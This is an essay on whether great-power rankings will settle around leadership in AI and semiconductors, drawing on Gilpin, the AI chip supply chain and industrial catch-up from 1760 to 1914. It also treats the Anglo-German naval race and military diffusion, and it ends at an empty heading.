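# Great-power order under AI and semiconductor competition: long-run stability and the transition to it

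## What a stable order among great powers is, and where AI chips come into it

A great power is a state strong enough that every other strong state must plan around it. Great powers hold ranks and live under rules, some written and some unwritten, that the strongest had the most say in making. When a new source of strength appears, as steam-driven industry and later nuclear weapons did, the ranks and rules for a while no longer match the states' actual strength. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be another such source. Scholars and governments disagree about whether great-power ranks and rules will settle around whichever states lead in AI and in the supply of the chips it runs on, and about what may happen before then.

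### Strength, rank and rules

Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from the American political scientist Robert Gilpin. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, set out to explain how the uneven growth of states' power changes the arrangements among them. By power Gilpin means simply a state's military, economic and technological capabilities. The definition leaves out morale and the quality of leaders, which often decide how a particular contest ends, but one can at least try to count what it covers. The distribution of power is the way those capabilities divide among states. ("State" is shorthand too: for Gilpin it means the people who hold authority in a country, working within limits that powerful groups at home set for them.)

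A state's rank differs from its strength. Gilpin calls rank prestige and defines it as reputation for power, meaning what other governments believe about a state's capacities and its willingness to use them. Most daily diplomacy depends on prestige, because a state whose strength everybody recognises can usually get its way without a fight. Gilpin quotes the economist Ralph Hawtrey on the danger that a government might come to believe it is stronger than its standing suggests and fight to prove it, since nobody can measure strength exactly until a war tests it.

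The order also includes rules for how states conduct diplomacy, fight and trade. Some of these rules are customs, but the most important come from peace conferences. Gilpin treats the settlements of Westphalia (1648), Utrecht (1713), Vienna (1815) and Versailles (1919) as successive constitutions of the European state system.

Strength, rank and rules need not settle at the same time. Industrial or computing capacity can grow several-fold within a few years, but a state's reputation takes longer to change because other governments have to notice the growth and believe that it will matter. Rules usually change last, because the states that wrote them have good reason to keep them. After their defeat in 1945, West Germany and Japan built strong economies and gained rank in trade and monetary affairs, but, as Gilpin stresses, they did so within an economic order that the United States had largely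 created and defended with its own forces.

Scholars also disagree about which of these "international order" refers to. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) sorts the disagreement by school. Realists equate the order with the distribution of power, so for them it changes when a challenger overtakes the leader. Liberals mean the organisations, treaties and laws, which might outlive the dominance of the state that built them. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, mean the underlying norms. China's growth may therefore already be changing the order in the realist sense, but it could leave the order standing in the liberal sense. The paper also offers a test for changes in the rules. Shifting some voting shares at the International Monetary Fund alters little, whereas a Fund that China led, and that lent without conditions, would be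 a different institution. The broad sense is the most useful for the question about AI, so here an international order means the whole arrangement of strength, rank and rules among states at a given time.

A great-power order is stable when the leading states' ranks change slowly, their influence roughly matches their strength, and none of them expects to gain by upsetting the arrangement by force. A transition is the period between the arrival of a new source of power and a stable order. Gilpin sets a stricter standard, calling a system stable only if no state believes it profitable to try to change it by any means. The narrower test of force seems better for rivals who will certainly go on competing in trade and technology. Both standards depend on what governments expect, which outsiders cannot see, so an observer may recognise a stable order only some years into it.

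### How an order drifts out of balance

Gilpin treats states roughly as economists treat firms. A state tries to change the system when it expects the gains to exceed the costs, and it keeps taking territory or extending its political and economic reach until the cost of going further equals the gain. The system is in equilibrium when every powerful state has reached that point. States in equilibrium still quarrel and even fight limited wars. The Congress of Vienna settlement survived both until the economic, technological and political upheavals of the later nineteenth century ended it.

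An equilibrium erodes for two reasons. States grow at different rates, so a state that was once too weak to challenge the arrangement can become strong enough to do so. The cost of upholding the status quo also tends to rise faster than the economic capacity to pay for it. A new technology can encourage a challenge by increasing the gains from success or by making the attempt easier. Meanwhile, rank, territory and rules still reflect the strength that states had at the last settlement. Gilpin calls this mismatch disequilibrium, and it leads to a crisis over who runs the system. He allows that states may resolve the crisis peacefully, but on his reading the principal mechanism in history has been hegemonic war, a war that decides which state or states will dominate. The peace treaty then sets rules that reflect the new distribution of strength, and the cycle starts over.

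Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traces the idea to Thucydides's history of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. Athenian trade and naval power grew while Sparta, the established leader, fell behind. The other Greek cities gathered into two blocs, and a series of diplomatic disputes then led to a war between the blocs over the whole hierarchy. In this account, a stable system has a clear hierarchy with one unchallenged state at the top. An unstable system is not enough to cause a great war, but it makes small crises far more dangerous.

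Gilpin offered his theory as a plausible reading of history. He said that he had not tested it scientifically, and he did not claim that it could predict events. In the most recent case, as He and colleagues point out, the Cold War ended and a world of two leading powers gave way to one under American leadership in relative peace. This counts against any claim that war is inevitable, but the Soviet Union collapsed, so nobody had to make room for a challenger that was overtaking the leader. That is the situation that interested Thucydides and that people have in mind when they talk about China.

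Another weakness in Gilpin's theory bears directly on AI. One of his five starting assumptions is that a new equilibrium follows the crisis. This may well be true, but the theory isn't evidence for something it assumes.

### From a chip design to a data centre

In this scheme, AI first affects the technological part of power, and its effects may spread to the economic and military parts. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, keeps improving and changes most sectors of the economy. On that view, rivalry over AI depends increasingly on how well institutions use the technology and on who controls data centres and chips. No country makes a leading AI chip entirely by itself.

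Making an AI chip starts with a design. Nvidia, in California, is the best-known designer, and the other leading ones, AMD, Google and Amazon, are also American. Engineers draw the circuits with specialised software, supplied mainly by two more American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. All four designers outsource the manufacturing of these chips to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs.

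The foundry needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to an undated MacroPolo guide to the chip industry.

Making an AI chip requires three components, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Logic wafers carry the circuits that do the calculating. High-bandwidth memory stores data and feeds it to those circuits very fast. Advanced packaging joins the two.

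The main maker of logic chips is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI estimates controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, most of it in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a second-quarter figure from the market research firm TrendForce. That figure is lower because it covers all foundry work, including older kinds of chip.

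High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix's share of second-quarter revenue at 50% and Micron's at 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue was $8.7 billion and SK hynix's was $7.6 billion. The change would not affect the ranking of states, since both firms are South Korean.

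TSMC also does the packaging. Its process, CoWoS, sets the logic chip and the stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic chip about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, then packages it about eight weeks later.

Finished chips go into data centres, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands of them. As of late 2026, the largest that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing capacity of nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. The next four largest are also in the United States. Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

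Control over AI chips depends on several inputs, and the one that limits production changes over time. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory did. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become scarcer as well. In 2025 the four American designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, because the same factories also make chips for phones and personal computers. Designers could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but for more memory they mostly had to wait for new capacity.

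Holding an indispensable step in the chip supply chain does not make a state a great power either. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each hold at least one, which gives them leverage, perhaps a lot of leverage, but does not put them level with the United States or China. The United States is strong in chip design and data centres but depends on others' factories to make the chips. "Leading in chips" is therefore a vague phrase, since a country can lead in some steps and depend on others for the rest.

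The whole chain produces compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models. More compute lets a developer train bigger models on more data, run more experiments and serve more users. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that greater training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Among the models the paper covers, compute at the frontier grew roughly 5,000-fold. Effects specific to particular companies explain 14–18% of the differences across models generally, so know-how also matters. The frontier figure is based on scores on one test, MMLU-Pro, which does not directly measure military or economic strength.

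It also concerns only the best models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. It therefore keeps getting more expensive to stay at the frontier and cheaper to use models that were there a year or two ago. Whether that favours the leader or the followers depends on how much more the newest models are worth to a state than slightly older ones, and nobody has settled that.

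### Four routes to stability

If AI does redistribute power, there are four main ways in which an order might settle again.

- Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or from one state to another. If every strong state soon has much the same AI, no rank depends for long on having had it first, though some economies may put it to better use than others.
- Preponderance is a lead so large that no rival or likely coalition can challenge it. The order holds because trying to upset it would be hopeless.
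- Under mutual deterrence no state attacks, because its rival could still do it unbearable damage in return. Nuclear powers whose weapons can survive a first strike are the standard case.
- Negotiated rules are limits on weapons, technology or conduct that rivals accept because each prefers them to an open contest. The obvious difficulty is that a rising state cannot easily bind itself not to use its future strength.

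Diffusion and preponderance conflict, and both positions appear in a 2026 collection on the geopolitics of AI edited by the historian Hal Brands. Amer Alnajar, reviewing it, quotes Brands's claim that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.) Mark Leonard's chapter instead predicts that AI will become a commodity and the first mover's advantage will disappear. Alnajar points out that Brands himself thinks first movers eventually get overtaken, but applies this only to the leads of America's rivals. The objection seems fair. It doesn't settle whether the American lead will end, but anyone who bases stability on that lead needs to explain why it should last. Alnajar also notes that the book has no Chinese or Indian contributor. This matters for Brands's claim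 because preponderance brings stability only if the weaker governments agree that they have nothing to gain by force.

He and colleagues expect the United States and China to avoid a major war partly because of nuclear deterrence, partly because states increasingly compete through institutions and economic pressure, and partly because critical technologies spread. They say this could change if one power or coalition gained a foolproof offensive capability, but they think that unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads so fast. Their confidence in deterrence therefore depends on their confidence in that spread, and both would weaken if the most capable AI turned out to be hard to copy.

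A stable order need not be just, and empires have often been stable. Gilpin says in a footnote that legitimacy in his sense "has very little to do with the justice of the system"; it means that the major powers accept the arrangement, however it affects everyone else. He et al. distinguish negative peace, which is change without violence, from positive peace, which adds prosperity and justice. Stabilisation guarantees at most negative peace. A stable order need not be safe either. Two states able to destroy each other may keep a steady peace for decades while a single false alarm could still lead to catastrophe, and states that have stopped fighting over rank could go on deploying AI systems that none of them controls well.

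The order may also never settle. A balance of Gilpin's sort needs relative strength to stay steady long enough for reputations and rules to catch up. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record-holders it names are all American, so the doubling has not by itself changed the ranking of states, but it indicates how quickly computing capacity can grow. If relative strength began to shift at anything like that speed, governments would be bargaining over a ranking that was already out of date, and the transition could continue.

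## Industrial leadership from 1760 to 1914: how slowly new technology changed the ranking of states

### How Britain gained its lead

In 1750 Britain produced only 1.9% of the world's manufacturing output, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. This was less than half of France's share and far below China's 32.8%. By 1860, after a century of mechanised cotton spinning, coal-fired ironmaking and steam power, Britain's share had risen to 19.9%. These early figures are rough estimates, but the rise would still be very large even if they contain substantial errors.

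Britain's rise in total manufacturing output was also slow. In 1860 it had only just caught up with China, which still made 19.7% of the world's manufactures, mostly by hand. Yet Britain had already defeated China in the war of 1839–42. Output per person explains that result better than total output does. Estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, reprinted by Macmillan, put Britain's industrialisation per head at sixteen times China's by 1860, and industrialised economies produced steamships and heavy guns. So a state's rank can change well before its total output overtakes its rivals'.

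Kelly and O'Rourke (2023) explain in *Industrial policy on the frontier* that part of Britain's lead was an accident of policy. To protect the wool trade, Parliament banned imports of printed Indian cottons in 1701 and the wearing of cotton cloth in 1721. The second ban exempted fustian, a mixture of linen and cotton, so English workshops went on making it. When linen yarn became more expensive, they had a reason to replace the linen with cotton, and the new spinning machines made that possible. The navy also helped by pressing its suppliers for better iron and guns, because a gun that burst on a crowded deck was a catastrophe. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a way of drilling a cannon's bore out of solid metal, then used the technique to make cylinders for James Watt's steam engine.

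France produced many of the main breakthroughs of the time, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar. Ding thinks Britain's advantage was that the people who worked with machines there understood applied mechanics better, on average.

### The bans on emigration and machine exports

British governments tried to keep both workers and machines at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major acts that Parliament passed for this purpose between 1695 and 1799. The first covered frames for knitting stockings. An act of 1718 restricted the emigration of artisans, and one of 1749 made it a crime to entice any manufacturing worker abroad. Acts of 1774 and 1781 covered textile machinery, and the second also covered models and plans. *Damming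 the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists acts of 1785 and 1786 that added the metal trades and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. Under the Irish version of the law, a recruiter of textile workers risked a £500 fine and a year in prison.

Foreign governments had given Parliament reason to worry. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent several decades in French service. According to *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history by the industrial-heritage network ERIH, he collected samples of English tools and products and recruited experienced English workmen.

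It was hard to stop workmen from emigrating, because an artisan without tools looked like any other passenger. Samuel Slater, a young cotton-mill worker in Derbyshire, read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machines. He sailed for America in 1789 and later set up cotton spinning in Rhode Island. Designs left Britain as well. Francis Cabot Lowell of Massachusetts obtained the design of the power loom in 1810–11, which Jeremy counts among the most effective industrial espionage of the period.

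A machine was less useful without someone who understood it. In 1783 a spinning mule, the most advanced spinning machine of the time, reached Philadelphia, but Joseph Hague, who had already built a simpler machine there, could not put it together. In the 1820s British manufacturers were still giving Parliament conflicting evidence about what a foreigner needed to build a machine. London engineers led by Henry Maudslay thought the French could work from drawings in encyclopaedias. Mill owners from Manchester and Glasgow thought they would need a full-size machine, because even a scale model would not be enough. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay, who had developed precision tools for cutting metal, was judging foreigners by what those tools made possible, before foreigners had them.

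By then smuggling was routine. In August 1843 William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, described to the House of Commons how it worked (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). Exporters took machines apart and sent the pieces separately. Customs officers sometimes seized a few, but hardly anybody else wanted part of a machine, so the owners bought the pieces back for a nominal sum and exported them after all. The ban covered old and clumsy designs but left out valuable new ones. A blog post on Jeremy's research, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, adds that smugglers could buy insurance against discovery. Machines could also leave legally. The government could license exports, and in August 1843 a speaker in the House of Lords said that Treasury orders already allowed the export of most machines on the banned list (Hansard).

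Gladstone also argued that the ban achieved little even where it worked. A foreign mill owner paid 20–30% more for a locally made machine than a British competitor paid for a British one. If Britain lifted the ban, freight and import duties would offset most of that difference, so the foreigner would save only 5–10% on the machine. Machinery accounted for about 5% of the value of the finished goods, so the saving on the goods would be half a percent at most. The ban was also helping foreign machine makers. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation and the average over the latest five years was £146,000.

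Gladstone was presenting a repeal bill and had just met machine-makers who wanted the orders, so these figures come from an advocate. But customs officials had been calling the law ineffective since 1824. Jeremy, using the records of the Board of Trade, which helped run the policy, also finds that it became increasingly contradictory and hard to enforce. Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824 and the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

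The bans may still have delayed Britain's rivals by some years, since nobody can observe how fast they would have learned without them. But the dates show that acquiring a technology was a small part of catching up. A century after Slater sailed, the American economy as a whole was still less productive than the British one.

### When the United States and Germany caught up

| Share of world manufacturing output, % | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
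|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |

British industry kept growing while it lost its lead. Macmillan's figures, from the University of Toronto, show British industrial output rising by 81% between the early 1870s and the early 1900s. Over the same thirty years, German output rose to about three and a half times its initial level and American output to almost four and a half times. The annual growth rates were roughly 2.0% for Britain, 4.3% for Germany and 5.1% for the United States.

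The time a rival needs to overtake the leader depends on how far behind it starts and how much faster it grows. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's output to the rival's, divided by the difference in their growth rates. A rival that has 70% of the leader's output and grows 1 percentage point a year faster needs ln(1/0.70) ÷ 0.01, or about 36 years. If it grows 3 points faster, it needs about 12 years.

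Germany was almost exactly in this position in 1900, when it had 71% of Britain's manufacturing output. It had been gaining on Britain by about 3.3% a year since 1880, and at that pace would have drawn level around 1910. This is consistent with Bairoch's per-head estimates for 1913, which give Germany an index of 85 and Britain 115. Germany had about 67 million people and the United Kingdom about 46 million, so Germany's total was about 8% larger. By the same method, the United States had 64% of Britain's output in 1880 and would have passed it around 1893.

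The United States became the largest manufacturer before it became the most industrialised country per head. On Macmillan's index of industrialisation per head, it scored 69 in 1900, against Britain's 100. By 1913 it had moved ahead, by 126 to 115. Americans outnumbered the British by almost two to one in 1900, which explains how the United States could lead in total output while trailing per head. A state with enough people can therefore become the largest industrial power before it uses technology better than the old leader.

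Broadberry and Irwin's *Labor Productivity in Britain and America During the Nineteenth Century* finds that the United States was already well ahead of Britain in industrial labour productivity, or output per worker, by 1840. The two countries were about level in farming, and Britain was ahead in services. The British economy as a whole remained more productive, partly because so many Americans worked on farms, where output per worker was relatively low. The United States took a decisive overall lead only in the 1890s.

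Industrial leadership did not immediately give the United States a matching rank among states. In 1914 Britain still had the largest navy, and sterling was still the main currency of world trade. The United States wrote the main rules of the international economy only in the 1940s, about half a century after it became the largest manufacturer. Germany's strength had more immediate consequences because Germany was close to Britain and was building a battle fleet.

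### Leading sectors and diffusion

Scholars disagree about what the overtaking states did right. The older explanation is that a state becomes the leading power by getting early control of a leading sector, a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), by George Modelski and William Thompson, is one of the fullest statements of this theory. In their account, major innovations come in clusters, roughly every fifty or sixty years, and each cluster creates a few new industries, such as cotton and iron in late eighteenth-century Britain. The country where these industries first take off earns monopoly profits while it has few competitors, and this new wealth pays for a navy and for influence abroad. The profits shrink as other countries learn to make the same goods, and the next cluster then gives the same state or a different one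 the chance to lead.

If this is right, most of the gains arrive early and depend on keeping the lead. The institutions that matter are those that produce inventions and keep them from spreading: research laboratories, training for the most gifted scientists, close ties with the key industries, and secrecy.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that this explanation focuses on the wrong industries and the wrong people. Ding starts from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which have so many uses that no country can monopolise them. But they raise productivity only after many industries have developed their own supporting inventions and changed how they operate. This takes decades, though it goes faster in a country with many people who can adapt the technology to a particular trade. Productivity then rises across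 most of that country's economy at once, and the country overtakes its rivals by sustaining faster growth.

Here the gains come late but are broad. They depend on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools, courses and technical associations that widen the supply of engineering skill. This included mechanics' institutes with night lectures in the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees by the late twentieth century. "It is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most", Ding writes, as quoted on The New Bazaar.

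The years from 1870 to 1914 are a good test, because Germany led in the most science-based new industry and the United States led in productivity. Just before the First World War, German firms and their foreign subsidiaries made 90% of the world's dyes. They had reached that share by the methods recommended in leading-sector theory, though they began in the 1860s by pirating the first synthetic dyes, which British and French laboratories had made. Germany's first national patent law, in 1877, protected the process for making a dye but not the dye itself, so a competitor could look for another way to make it. According to Kelly and O'Rourke, German dye firms then began to set up their own research laboratories. British law protected the dye itself, even if nobody made it in Britain. Foreigners took out 600 British patents on coal-tar dyes between 1891 and 1895 and produced none of those dyes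 there.

Such dominance did not give German factories a general productivity lead, even over British ones. Broadberry and Burhop find in *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* that output per worker in manufacturing was broadly similar in the two countries from 1871 to 1938. If leading sectors decided the ranking, Germany's dominance should have helped to make it the most productive economy. The United States, meanwhile, was sending its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates.

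Ding attributes American success to the spread of machine tools, which cut and shape metal. They could make parts nearly identical, so that the parts were interchangeable, and makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars all used the same skills. The United States trained a wide base of mechanical engineers to do this work. It also benefited a lot from chemistry without leading the science, by applying basic chemical processes on a large scale in many industries.

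The theory of leading sectors becomes harder to test if its defenders can choose the sector after seeing which state won. For example, they could reasonably argue that steel was a leading sector and that by the 1890s the United States was making more of it than any other country.

The productivity figures also raise problems for Ding's argument. *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (Broadberry 1998) compares the three economies sector by sector from 1870 to 1990. Both countries overtook Britain largely by moving workers and capital out of farming and by improving their relative position in services. Their relative position in manufacturing mattered less. This partly fits Ding's emphasis on diffusion, since a technology that spreads through the whole economy ought to reach offices and railways too. But machine tools are harder to credit with the overtaking, because American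 industry was already ahead in 1840. Ding's case that German chemicals were not decisive therefore looks stronger than his case that American machine tools were.

Because the great powers make a very small sample, Ding also ran a statistical test on a much wider set of countries. It examines the link between a country's training in software engineering and the spread of computers through its economy. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on the book in the journal *Asia Policy*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) generally accept that the statistics and the case studies together support the emphasis on diffusion. But the test covers only the step from skills to adoption. It cannot show that faster adoption changes the ranking among great powers, because most of the countries in the sample could never be great powers.

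### Why electric factories took forty years

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explained the delay. It responded to a puzzle the economist Robert Solow had posed in 1987, that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that electricity had once shown the same pattern.

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electrification took roughly another twenty years to reach the halfway mark. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. David attributes about half of that decade's acceleration in productivity growth to electric motors.

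Factories were slow to gain from electricity because their buildings had been designed for steam. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts. According to Ding, owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained little. The gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order the work required, instead of wherever the shafts ran. They could also stop one machine without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But the old factories still made money, and few owners would tear down a profitable plant to get a better layout. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design for it.

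Electricity came too late to have created the American lead over Britain, though it may have widened it. The American economy overtook the British one in the 1890s, when electric motors were still rare in factories and a generation before electricity brought its productivity gains. This is one reason Ding gives so much weight to machine tools, which had been spreading for decades by then.

In a 2023 article on electricity and military power, Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology affects armed forces broadly but late, partly through its effect on the wider economy. They expect it to favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. If so, a state that is first to put a new technology into a weapon could still fall behind a rival that does so later but has a better industrial base.

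The forty-year delay in this case depended on how long factory buildings lasted and how quickly people learned, so it may not hold for other technologies. Ding expects AI to need several decades too, but others dispute this because AI might speed up its own improvement.

### Objections to the diffusion theory

Drezner, a scholar of international politics, finds the theory persuasive about the past but of little use for the future. He argues that people recognise a general-purpose technology only once it has spread, so a government following Ding's advice cannot be sure which technology to prepare for. If green energy turned out to have wider uses than AI, it would probably need different training and institutions. Ding agrees that foresight is limited. The example given on The New Bazaar was nanotechnology, which many people about twenty years earlier had expected to be transformative.

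In the roundtable, Ding replies that researchers have at least begun to measure these things in advance. One method, by Sergio Petralia, counts the technical fields represented among patents that use a technology's vocabulary. In the interview, Ding adds that machine learning patents are cited in a much wider range of fields than biotechnology patents. This is useful evidence of breadth, but patents record what inventors are trying, and the theory is about what an entire economy ends up doing. A better test would be to write down predictions today and check them in twenty years.

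The delay creates a second difficulty for governments. Drezner argues that if a change of rank begins decades before anyone can see it, it is too far off for even the most far-sighted politician to plan for. Ding mentions the workforce training in the American CHIPS and Science Act as the right kind of long-term investment. Governments can also avoid harming themselves, for instance by not turning away the foreign students who widen their base of engineers. Beyond that, Ding leaves the response to policymakers, since his book was meant to explain how technology changes the ranking.

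Drezner's other complaint is that the book is "devoid of politics". Spreading a technology creates winners and losers at home, and Ding says little about the trade-offs or who would resist. Wei and Solingen raise a related question about which arrangements for training engineers work, and how one could tell before seeing the outcome. Without a way to tell, the theory may amount to the claim that diffusion succeeded where it happened. In his reply, Ding concedes that the book doesn't specify the arrangements and that their form has changed from one revolution to the next. He gives a partial account of the politics, in which diffusion benefits scattered groups while backing one key industry benefits a narrower set. He suggests that decentralised systems of science and education may cope better, but presents this as a question for further research.

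That account would explain why governments often prefer to support a few prominent industries even if broad training would do more for growth. Britain's bans on exporting machines partly fit it. Cotton manufacturers had a clear interest in keeping machines from foreign competitors, and Britain began to relax the bans after machine-making had grown into an industry with its own interests.

Wei and Solingen also object that Ding treats each economy too much in isolation. States depend on foreign suppliers, platforms and technical standards, and a leader may choose to share technology or withhold it. They ask when a leading state would accept the spread of its technology to others, as the United States did with China for several decades. Ding's reply does not address this directly. In the interview, Ding says that even the most advanced economies now get most of their productivity gains from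 abroad, so trade openness is crucial. This explains how a state benefits from openness, but Wei and Solingen also ask what happens when another state restricts access.

The nineteenth century is only a limited guide to that question. American mills began with British know-how, and German dye-makers began with British and French discoveries, so both rising powers depended on foreigners at first. Neither did for long, because a good mechanic could eventually build a spinning machine from local wood and iron. A leader would have had much more power to hold its rivals back if they could not make the equipment themselves.

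## When a change of rank leads to war: from the Anglo-German naval race to bargaining theory

The United States and Germany both overtook Britain in industry. Britain settled its quarrels with the United States but went to war with Germany, so a change in industrial rank cannot by itself explain why a transition leads to war.

### How Britain made room for the United States

In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain submit the disputed border between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration. Britain refused. In December President Grover Cleveland told Congress that an American commission would determine the border and that the United States would resist any British claim beyond it. Britain had a much stronger navy, but it agreed to arbitrate. In 1899 the tribunal awarded Britain most of the disputed land, but by agreeing to arbitrate Britain had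 conceded that the United States had a say in such disputes throughout the Americas.

More concessions followed. In 1901 Britain gave up its right under an 1850 treaty to an equal say over any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border sided with the three Americans against the two Canadians. By 1906 the Royal Navy had withdrawn most of its ships from North American and Caribbean waters.

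Britain could make these concessions without endangering its main interests. American demands concerned the Americas, far from the British Isles and the sea routes to India. In a war, Britain could hardly have defended Canada on land. It also had more pressing rivals in France, Russia and Germany. Historians often add that a shared language and similar politics made American strength look less threatening. It's hard to say how much that mattered, since the material reasons already favoured giving way.

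### HMS Dreadnought and the race with Germany

Germany's new fleet was harder to accommodate because Britain imported much of its food by sea. The German Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 set out a massive expansion directed against Britain, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a fleet that could be smaller than the Royal Navy but strong enough that fighting it would leave Britain vulnerable to other navies. He thought Britain would make concessions to avoid this. Instead, Britain reached agreements with Japan in 1902, France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and brought more of its battleships home.

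In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought. The ship had ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. It made older battleships second-rate, and Britain had more of those than any other country. The National Interest's *Dreadnought* puts the British lead at 25 first-class battleships when the ship entered service. Britain led by only one ship in the new class. Abbatiello notes in *Dreadnought, HMS* that critics blamed Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, for wiping out Britain's advantage.

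Fisher had a reasonable defence. Japan had started building a similar battleship in 1905, and the US Congress had approved two. If Britain had waited, it would probably have kept its old lead for only a year or two, and another navy might have led in the new class.

Britain still had the best shipyards, which had finished Dreadnought in little more than a year. In 1914 it had 29 ships of the new kind and Germany had 17, by Abbatiello's count. Including ships under construction, the totals were 45 and 26, according to 1914-1918-online. Either way, the ratio was about 1.7 to 1. The new design had made Britain's existing ships much less valuable, but it had not reduced the country's capacity to build more.

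Clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost immediately that Germany would lose the race, but German naval leaders struggled to admit it until 1914. Attempts to agree on limits failed. When the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, and Britain would not give one.

The naval race had effectively ended before the war began. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* calls it one of many causes of the war, but not the main one. Perhaps its most important effect was to give Britain a reason to side with France and Russia, which made it more likely that a war starting in eastern Europe would involve Britain.

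### Which military innovations spread quickly

Germany could copy Dreadnought within a few years, but rivals cannot copy every military innovation so easily. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the difference by an innovation's cost and by how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. The cost, which includes the price of each unit, tends to be lower if civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Reorganising is harder for a force that defines its task narrowly, spends little on experiments or has many long-established branches.

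An innovation that costs a lot but requires little reorganisation spreads quickly among rich states, but poor ones cannot afford it. Dreadnought seems to fit this pattern fairly well. Any navy that already operated battleships could use a better one if its government could pay, because it had the necessary officers, dockyards and tactics.

Aircraft carriers required much more reorganisation. A navy had to train pilots, learn to launch and recover groups of aircraft, and eventually accept that the battleship was no longer its most important ship. Britain built the first carriers, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were better at using them in large numbers. When an innovation requires this kind of change, the inventor's lead is at risk even if nobody copies the equipment, because a newer or more flexible force may learn to use the innovation first.

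On Horowitz's account, military uses of AI could spread in either way. Software that helps an existing headquarters plan faster would need little reorganisation, and civilian firms already make most of the technology. But replacing crewed ships and aircraft with large numbers of autonomous ones would threaten established branches and careers, so the state that invented them might not be the first to use them well.

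### Power transition theory

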